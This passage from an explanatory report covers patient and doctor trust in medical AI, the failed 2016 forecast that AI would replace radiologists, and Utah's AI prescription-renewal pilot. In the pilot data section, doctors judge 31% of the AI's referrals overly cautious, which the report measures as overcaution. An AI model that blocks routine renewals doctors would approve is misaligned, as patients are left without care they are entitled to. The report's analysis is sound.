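Doctors' own use of AI might make patients more willing to accept it, or it might make them trust the doctor less. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that most Americans surveyed were comfortable with AI being used in decisions about their care as long as human oversight remained, and that they were more comfortable with it than doctors were.

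Experimental results are less favourable. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice*, showed 2,280 people replies to medical questions. They told some participants that a doctor had written the replies, others that an AI had, and others that a doctor had worked with an AI. The text was the same in each case. People who thought AI was involved, even alongside a doctor, rated the replies as less reliable and less empathetic than people who thought a doctor had written them alone, and were less willing to follow the advice.

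A doctor's explicit recommendation may have a larger effect than a joint label. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Patients' Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Diagnosis*, asked Americans to imagine choosing between a specialist and an AI clinic for a diagnosis, and 53% preferred the human doctor. When the family doctor in the story explained that the AI had proved more accurate, the odds of choosing it rose by 48%, enough to move a group from 50% to about 60%. When the doctor instead presented AI as the established choice, the odds rose by 25%. These effects are larger than the 4 points that the Czech charts added to vaccination, but choosing a clinic in a story is much easier than turning up for an injection.

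Patients may also think less of doctors who use AI. In another experiment, *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. Some mentioned that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, and others did not mention AI. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic. On a five-point scale, their willingness to book an appointment was about 3.6 when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.3 when the doctor used it for administration and just under 3.2 for diagnosis or treatment.

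The drop of less than half a point is modest. The result probably applies most to patients choosing a new doctor, because someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years has much better evidence of her competence than an advertisement. Still, even using AI for paperwork lowered ratings, although paperwork has no obvious effect on a patient's treatment.

Doctors may follow an AI's advice themselves and still think less of a colleague who admits to doing so. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer Perceptions of Clinicians Using Generative AI in Medical Decision-Making*, asked 276 clinicians to rate the clinical skill of a fictional doctor on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.9 when the doctor did not use AI, 5.0 when she used it to check her own judgement and 3.8 when she relied on it as her main tool. Clinicians seem less critical when they judge the advice itself. In a randomised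 study of internal medicine faculty, described in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), doctors rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's and followed it at nearly the same rate, whichever source they believed it came from.

Patients, too, often cannot tell a doctor's advice from an AI's when nobody tells them the source. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice Despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) gave 300 adults written answers to medical questions from doctors and from an AI. The participants could hardly tell them apart, and they rated even the AI's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors'. Many were willing to act on the inaccurate ones. An AI label seems to reduce trust more than the content of the advice does.

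The loss of trust seen in the experiments gives doctors a reason to use AI without mentioning it. When the AMA asked doctors to rank seven possible regulations by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, a requirement to tell patients about its use came last. Patients are not very open about their own use either. In the same survey, 30% of doctors thought most of their patients were using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients had told them so. A doctor who doesn't mention using AI avoids losing trust but also gives up the chance to recommend a good tool or warn a patient about a bad one.

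## Radiologists after the 2016 forecast of their replacement

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, forecast that software would do the work of radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans, better than they could. Ten years later the United States has more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists also sign most American scan reports, which raises the suspicion that they protected their own jobs.

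### What Hinton forecast

In 2016 Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." According to a New Republic essay by a trainee radiologist, he thought it "just completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His forecast was therefore for 2021, or 2026 at the latest.

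The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke, separates the forecast about software from the advice about training. Hinton was an expert on whether software could learn to diagnose from images. He knew much less about regulation, insurance and the rest of a radiologist's work, which also affected whether hospitals would then need fewer radiologists.

The forecast also left "better" undefined. If it meant better at a single task, it came true early. CheXNet, a free model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* by the researcher Deena Mousa. On a broader reading, software would have to report everything that matters on any scan, and most products on sale in 2025 still looked for one finding in one type of image.

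American doctors train for five years after medical school to become radiologists. If hospitals had followed the advice and taken no new trainees from 2017, the country would now be missing five classes of about 1,100 radiologists each, or roughly 15% of the workforce.

### Ten years of figures

The table compares earlier figures with the latest available. The national headcount comes from Medicare records, reported by Imaging Technology News (2024), and the number of training posts from AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* gives the figures for the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Mousa gives the earlier pay figure, and AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth* gives the later one. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts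 the AI products authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator.

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists enrolled in Medicare | 30,723 (2014) | 36,024 (2023) |
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic | about 260 (2016) | over 400 (2025) |
| Training posts offered | 1,297 (2022) | 1,477 (2026) |
| Average pay | about $350,000 (2015) | $571,000 (2025) |
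| AI devices authorised per year, all specialties | 2 (average, 1995–2014) | 331 (2025) |

Pay rose by about 60%, but consumer prices rose by about a third, so the real gain was nearer a fifth.

APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, found that the number of applicants for training in diagnostic radiology had fallen by 15.5% since 2023. Fear of AI may be one reason, and the trainee in The New Republic knew a few people who had chosen other careers because of such forecasts. The fall in applicants has barely affected the supply of radiologists so far, because the number of training posts limits it. Hospitals filled 1,128 of 1,129 diagnostic posts in 2022 and 1,214 of 1,239 in 2026.

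Demand for scans is growing faster than the number of radiologists, according to Elizabeth Rula of the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, interviewed in Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology*. The American College of Radiology reports that the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. The Neiman Institute expects the shortage of radiologists to last until 2055 and projects that imaging will grow 17% to 27% by then, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*.

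Companies have produced AI for radiology much faster than radiologists have taken it up. By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices, 1,094 of them in radiology. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) put the total for all specialties above 1,600 by September 2026. Yet Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and a 2026 AuntMinnie opinion article, *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, still puts the share at roughly half. A radiologist who uses one stroke detector counts the same in these figures as one at the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 models.

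### Hinton's later view

In 2023 Hinton revised his forecast, saying software would match radiologists in 10 or 15 years, according to The New Republic. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

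Hinton went further in a June 2026 interview, published as Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had not expected cheaper reading to lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who became a radiologist because he didn't much like people, and who only read scans. Hinton did not blame the profession in either explanation. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few difficult ones, but he no longer claims to know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

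### Software that did worse outside the test

A model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply its training data, according to Mousa. Hospitals use different equipment and record patients differently, and the training sets leave out blurred images and doubtful diagnoses. One radiologist described software that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Of the models the FDA authorised in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. A careful hospital would therefore have to check each product on its own patients before relying on it.

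The models' limited coverage was as much of a problem as their accuracy. About 60% of the models were for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but these covered a minority of American scans. A hospital that bought all of them in 2021 would still have needed a radiologist to look at the rest of each image, whether or not the law required a signature.

An older technology gives some idea of how radiologists respond to software when they face no barriers to using it. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare kept making the extra payment until 2018.

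Radiologists thus adopted a weak product quickly when it brought in a fee and left them in charge, which suggests they were not hostile to software in general. The experience may also have made them warier of later products, although nobody seems to have measured that.

### The rest of the job and the demand for scans

*Premature Autopsy*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, quotes John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, as saying that people who made such forecasts "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". In a 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa describes, staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, teaching, and discussing results with other doctors. Radiologists who work from home probably spend a much larger share of their time interpreting images, so 36% may be low for the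 profession today.

Even so, the figure allows a rough estimate of how much extra imaging would keep radiologists as busy as before. If AI cut reading time by a fraction c, and the other work grew in step with the number of scans, the necessary growth would be

1 / (1 − 0.36c) − 1

If reading time were halved, the number of scans would have to rise by 22% to keep radiologists equally busy, which is in the middle of the range that the Neiman Institute projects by 2055. Eliminating reading time would require 56% more scans. Radiologists' other tasks therefore explain why they would not disappear, but not why hospitals are short of them, which depends on demand.

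Demand for imaging had grown before, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Within a year of the change, Vancouver General's radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans. Results came back sooner, doctors ordered more scans, and no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

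Hinton's explanation is that AI is now having the same effect. This seems premature, since half of radiologists were not using AI at all and many of the others used it on few of their scans. Other causes are better documented. Eric Christensen, research director at the Neiman Institute, says in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) that emergency doctors without time for a full examination find it easier to send the patient for a scan. The population is also ageing. Rising demand probably explains most of the growth in jobs and pay, but it would have caused that growth without AI.

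### Payment, liability and the signature

American rules make it much easier to sell software that assists a radiologist than software that replaces one. The maker of an assistive tool has to show that the tool performs as well as a product already on the market, and a licensed doctor must still read the scan and sign the report. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that the tool will reject scans it can't read reliably. If an autonomous tool has a hidden fault, no doctor is there to notice before it harms thousands of people.

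Insurers add a second barrier. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and in a 2024 survey more than 38% of radiologists had been sued, according to Issue Number One. Mousa found that many malpractice policies now cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed. One insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that let software sign reports would risk paying for the mistakes itself. These contracts are good evidence that the barrier exists, but weaker evidence that it delayed adoption before 2025, because there was little autonomous radiology software to insure then.

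Radiologists have the most control over complex scans. In 2022 they read 97.3% of CT scans and 91.0% of MR scans for patients in traditional Medicare, but only 33.9% of ultrasounds, according to *Imaging market share analysis shows 28% of image interpretation performed by non-radiologists*. If radiologists' resistance were the main obstacle, AI ought to have spread furthest in ultrasound, but Mousa suggests ultrasound has been harder for AI because it has no standard viewing angle. The comparison is crude, since cardiologists and obstetricians may guard their own readings just as closely.

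Radiologists probably have less control over purchases than they used to, because more of them now work in places where other people share the decision. According to the American College of Radiology, the number of radiology-only practices fell by 31% between 2014 and 2023, while the number of multispecialty practices grew.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial, the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme, tested software that changed how much reading radiologists did but left the decision to them. It randomly assigned women in Sweden's programme to either the standard reading by two radiologists or reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and showed the radiologists its findings. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms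 and two read the high-risk ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later ones.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, interim analysis | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, later analysis | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back for more tests, interim analysis | 2.2% | 2.0% |
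| False positives, interim analysis | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

A higher detection rate could mean finding more harmless tumours. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to show that AI was not worse on this measure. It is therefore safer to conclude that AI support did not increase interval cancers than that it reduced them.

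The 44% saving comes mostly from removing the second reader. If every scan needs at least one reading and about 12% still get a second, total readings are 44% lower than if every scan were read twice, ignoring the meetings at which radiologists settle disagreements. The same design would save American radiologists little, because they usually read mammograms alone and the law requires that one reading.

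MASAI shows that software can save radiologists a lot of work even under a rule that reserves the decision for them. It cannot show how quickly screening programmes will adopt the method, because the researchers decided which women's scans went through the software.

### Eye screening without a specialist's signature

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, but regular eye photographs catch most cases in time. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which analyses these photographs without a doctor's review. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. In a trial of 900 patients it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the eye disease and 90.7% of those without it.

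Few new medical products have had so many obstacles removed. The maker of the AI screening software accepts liability for its errors if clinics follow the FDA's conditions, which exclude children and anyone already diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the American Diabetes Association endorsed autonomous AI screening in its 2020 standards of care. In 2021 the screening got its own billing code, 92229, so clinics could charge insurers for it.

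Uptake was still small. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, an analysis covering 2019 to 2023 found that fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI-based screening. The first two years came before the billing code, and many patients were ineligible because they already had the eye disease, so the figure understates the code's effect. The maker reports that over 1,000 clinics have the system, but clinics may seldom use it.

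Adoption stayed under 5% for five years, though it could still speed up, since new technologies often spread slowly at first. Permission, insurance cover and professional endorsement together were not enough to make it fast. A clinic still has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and find time in the visit, while much of the benefit goes to patients and insurers years later. Electronic records had the same problem before the government paid hospitals to install them.

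Autonomous eye screening also still requires a clinician. IDx-DR is a prescription device, so a clinician must order the test even though no specialist reads it. Utah's recent waiver for AI prescription renewals instead concerns the prescriber's signature.

The product does seem to help when a clinic offers it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which young people offered the AI exam were more likely to get screened and to see a specialist afterwards. The research team included staff of Digital Diagnostics, which makes the software.

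### How much to blame on the profession

If American law had stopped requiring a radiologist's signature in 2021, few hospitals could have dismissed many radiologists. The software they could have bought found certain strokes, bleeds and tumours, often less accurately than advertised, and someone would still have had to read the rest of each scan. Demand for scans was also rising. The signature rule was therefore mostly not what kept hospitals from replacing radiologists during the period Hinton's forecast covered.

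The profession is also not solely responsible for the signature requirement. The FDA and insurers impose it for reasons of their own, and they have grounds for caution. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only 0.2% of FDA-cleared AI devices had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. Perhaps a tenth of the forecast's failure can fairly be attributed to the profession. That figure is a judgement nobody has tested by measurement, but a share near half would be hard to defend when radiologists adopted computer-aided detection so readily and autonomous eye screening spread so slowly.

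New products in 2026 weaken the technical explanation. In September the FDA cleared an X-ray tool that detects and locates suspected abnormalities across the chest (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). DeepHealth built it on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The same month, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 described an imaging AI published in *Science* as the first general-purpose one to reach expert level (*Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了*, 2026). In November the FDA gave software that drafts radiology reports "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

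Some hospital managers are ready to go further. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. His hospitals would save money if he were right, and radiologists would lose income. Published trials do not yet support his claim for most kinds of scan. But if a product can soon draft a reliable report on a whole scan, a hospital that must still pay a radiologist to sign it will save much less than it could. The signature requirement would then slow AI adoption, which it did not do between 2016 and 2025, and radiologists' views on whether to keep it would matter much more.

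## Utah's AI prescription renewals and the medical board

State and federal laws in the United States let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. In January 2026 Utah announced that it had waived its own rules for Doctronic, a New York company whose AI renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The state's medical licensing board called for the programme to stop, but the state refused. Few governments have dropped the requirement for a profession's approval over its open objection, so the case directly tests how much that objection matters.

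### The sandbox and the agreement

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 through S.B. 149. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a government waives specific rules for a limited time to test a product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign any waiver. In medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

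The office, the Division and Doctronic signed their 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. All three parties signed this document, although its title calls it a draft.

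The Division promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription under the agreed procedure, but the agreement does not give the AI a licence. The Division made a similar promise to the doctors whose names appear on the renewals, who might otherwise face discipline for decisions they did not make. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

Doctronic supported its application with its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and its top diagnosis agreed in 81%. But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study is weak evidence that the AI can judge whether a drug someone has taken for ten years is still right for them.

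### How a renewal works

The patient creates a free account and reads a notice that the service uses AI, which also explains what will happen to the data and how to complain to the state. After an outside company checks the patient's identity, the patient photographs the old label or pill bottle, and the software reads the name, drug and dose. It then searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, to check whether a doctor has since changed the prescription.

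Next the AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or the case looks complicated, it passes the patient to a Utah-licensed doctor who works with Doctronic. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can consult one about any renewal. Medical Economics (2026) reported a $4 fee and a free video visit for anyone the AI does not clear.

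The AI may not write a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The list attached to the agreement has 192 entries, from blood pressure tablets and antidepressants to aspirin and vitamin E. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the number as 191. The office has removed two drugs, butalbital for headaches and flecainide for irregular heartbeat.

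Patients can renew a prescription only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician in person or by video. Doctronic does not tell the patient's usual doctor about a renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Patients therefore bypass their own doctor, even when another doctor checks the prescription.

### Three phases of doctor review

The agreement reduces the doctors' part in three steps.

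| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

State officials told the licensing board that doctors would review phase two renewals soon after the AI issued them, but Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check a 10% sample. Under the agreement, doctors must review every renewal for those 1,000 patients, and sampling starts only in phase three. An analysis by Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, gives the same figures, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

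The service becomes autonomous in phase two, because doctors no longer approve renewals beforehand. A doctor who finds a mistake the next day can still phone the patient, but the patient may already have taken the pill.

The office has since made phase one longer. Each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The original list sorts drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, the whole list will reach phase two only after doctors have checked at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

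### The board's letter and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that members complained to the AI office's director, Zach Boyd, at their March meeting. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately.

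They argued that each renewal is a medical decision. A doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or new drug interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The signatories were eight doctors and three physician assistants, who are licensed to treat patients alongside doctors. The two members who represent the public did not sign. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for May record that both explained why, but do not give their reasons.

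The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Boyd and the Division's director, Mark Steinagel, pointed out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They also said the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. The board ratified the letter unanimously at a public meeting on 21 May.

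The board could not stop the pilot because it only advises the Division, which has the power to license and discipline doctors. The 2024 law let the AI office and the Division jointly waive rules, including the one that gave Utah's doctors the authority to approve each prescription, and Steinagel had already signed.

### What the board changed

The board's objections still altered the pilot. On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded to concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised publicly. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide from the pilot and tightening the rules for several other drugs. Patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all increase the risk of bleeding, would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days, with laboratory results on file.

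These proposals suggest that the original safeguards were too weak. The office said the drug list excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it now wanted laboratory results for several medicines on the list.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. It now requires companies in the sandbox to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves.

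The board and the office have since formed a working group that comments on new proposals, which gives the board regular input but no veto. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that the five-member panel overseeing the renewals consisted of AI specialists and included no doctors.

### The first five months of data

In May the office published results from the pilot's first five months, all from phase one.

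| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of cases |
| Reviewing doctor agreed | 91% of recommended renewals |
| First or second reviewing doctor agreed | 97% of recommended renewals |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 28% of cases |
| Doctor thought this overly cautious | 31% of cases passed on |

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. If there were 250, for example, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval around the 91% would be about 86% to 94%.

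Across both kinds of decision, doctors agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). In about 9% of cases the AI was more cautious than the doctor. In about 6% it recommended a renewal when the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving it. The office welcomed the overcaution, but the 6% of cases where the AI was less cautious matter more for safety, because in phase two those prescriptions would go straight to the pharmacy.

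The 97% figure is probably too high. A renewal counted as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it, and the second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so second opinions could only raise the score. If second doctors had also rechecked the approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some.

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and relied mainly on information the AI had collected. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, warned in May that the AI's judgement can only be as good as the information it receives, and patients sometimes leave things out. The office has started an independent evaluation but does not appear to have published any findings.

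After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

Even if none of the 1,250 patients in the original first two phases came to serious harm, that would be weak evidence about rare harms. If n patients use a service and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 1,250 patients, that is about one in 400, which few people would accept for a routine renewal.

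Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one in the summer of 2026, so it had not yet provided any autonomous service. The company told Perrone that it expected to fully automate renewals soon. Stricter conditions, which the board probably helped bring about, may have slowed the pilot. Doctronic may also have had too few patients to finish phase one quickly. Without monthly counts of renewals, outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

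### Whether AI renewals would help patients

The state and the company argue that people miss doses because renewing a prescription is too much trouble. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. The AI office cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and notes that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites research that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year.

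The pilot could prevent only a small part of that harm. Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. His examples of friction included not being able to afford the drug, which an easier renewal does not solve. He also said that many patients come back for second and third prescriptions. That suggests they find the service convenient, but it does not show that they take their medicine more regularly. Three months in, the office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of the relevant measurements for later phases.

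The state has a stronger argument based on how renewals work without AI. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people whose earlier records they have not seen.

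The office conceded that this comparison has limits. Pharmacists usually meet the patient, and emergency doctors can examine them. A patient's history also matters most in long-term illness, because kidney function or blood pressure may have changed since the last visit. The office still decided not to require access to full health records. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and let them refuse both if they gave a reason. A strict requirement would have excluded many people with no regular doctor, who are among those the pilot is meant to help.

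The state says doctors often fall short of the renewal process that the board described. If most renewals get the reassessment in the board's description, the AI is worse for patients. If many get only a few seconds of a busy doctor's attention, it may be better. To find out, the state would need to compare the health of similar patients who renewed each way, but the agreement provides for no comparison group.

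### Doctors' organisations and the question of a licence

Doctors' organisations have mostly sided with the board. The Utah Medical Association told the board that AI should not replace care, according to the Utah Medical Board's June *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The Federation of State Medical Boards said its guidance covers AI that assists clinicians, and that it had written none for autonomous use. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, is also among the critics.

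The AMA issued a framework on AI in August 2026, and in November it adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The policy has no legal force, because states issue medical licences. Even if Utah accepted the policy, it would not end the state's pilots, because the AI has no licence and every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name.

The AMA's policy does conflict with one of Utah's longer-term ideas. Slides for the licensing board, in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list four possible ways to regulate medical AI. One would license it much like a doctor, after training that the FDA evaluates and a "digital residency" that the state monitors.

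Some doctors favour that approach. Eric Bressman, of the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that he does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. A licence that rigorous would probably be harder to get than a 12-month waiver. If doctors' organisations block licensing while states keep granting waivers, AI could prescribe under weaker standards than a licence would have set.

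### More pilots in Utah and beyond

Critics expected the programme to widen. Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after a health system has accepted it, and the new version gets less scrutiny than the first. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would become occasional instead of continuous.

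Utah now has five pilots in which AI renews prescriptions or recommends treatment.

| Company | What its AI may do |
|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams or gels |
| Expect Fitness | Assess patients after childbirth and guide physiotherapy exercises |

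In October 2026 the state announced three new pilots, covering renewals, acne and care after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Nolla's pilot gives its AI the most freedom, because the AI may start a patient on a treatment that no doctor has prescribed them before. Its price starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

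The office set tougher conditions for Nolla than it first had for Doctronic. In the first stage, two Utah doctors must independently approve every prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and must never miss a condition that should have stopped it. Doctronic's agreement listed how often its AI matched doctors as a benchmark but set no pass mark. Its first reviewers agreed with the AI 91% of the time, which would fail Nolla's 95% test. Counting second opinions raises the rate to 97%, which would pass. How second opinions are counted could therefore determine when an AI starts to prescribe alone.

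Two large hospital groups, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the programme, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). University of Utah academics and an Intermountain researcher also sit on the office's advisory group. Utah's medical profession is therefore divided, and the state can point to clinicians of its own when it answers the board's objections. Doctors may be more willing to mention an AI service to patients if their own hospital group supports the programme.

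The office had about 40 more proposals when it asked the board to help evaluate them, and it will send new proposals to outside evaluators. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. The company could request an extension of up to 12 months, but the office does not appear to have announced a decision.

Arizona and Texas also have AI sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one in January, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy adds Delaware. Doctronic has talked with Arizona regulators. A sandbox only lets a state waive its rules, so each state would still have to decide to let AI prescribe. Medical boards could have more influence over that decision in other states than in Utah, where the board is advisory. The Texas Medical Board makes and enforces its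 own rules, so its opposition would probably be harder to overrule.

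## Teachers, parents and AI in schools

Utah's doctors could stop AI from renewing prescriptions until the state waived the rule requiring a doctor's approval. No similar rule requires American teachers to approve the software pupils use in class. School districts, usually run by elected boards, choose and buy it. But teachers decide whether to use AI for their own work and what to tell pupils and parents about it, and their unions can bargain over it for thousands of members.

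### Kindergartens, modern mathematics and classroom machines

In the 1930s, Paul Mort, a professor at Columbia University's Teachers College, began measuring how fast schools change. He and his students asked school administrators, mostly through postal questionnaires, when their districts had introduced practices such as kindergartens. Mort concluded that a successful practice took about 15 years to reach 3% of districts, and about 20 more to reach nearly all districts in a state.

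If "nearly all" means 97%, a logistic curve through Mort's figures takes about 13 years to rise from 10% to 90% adoption, three times as long as hybrid corn took in Iowa. Mort also found that districts spending more per pupil adopted sooner. He studied practices that eventually succeeded, so his lags leave out those that schools tried and dropped.

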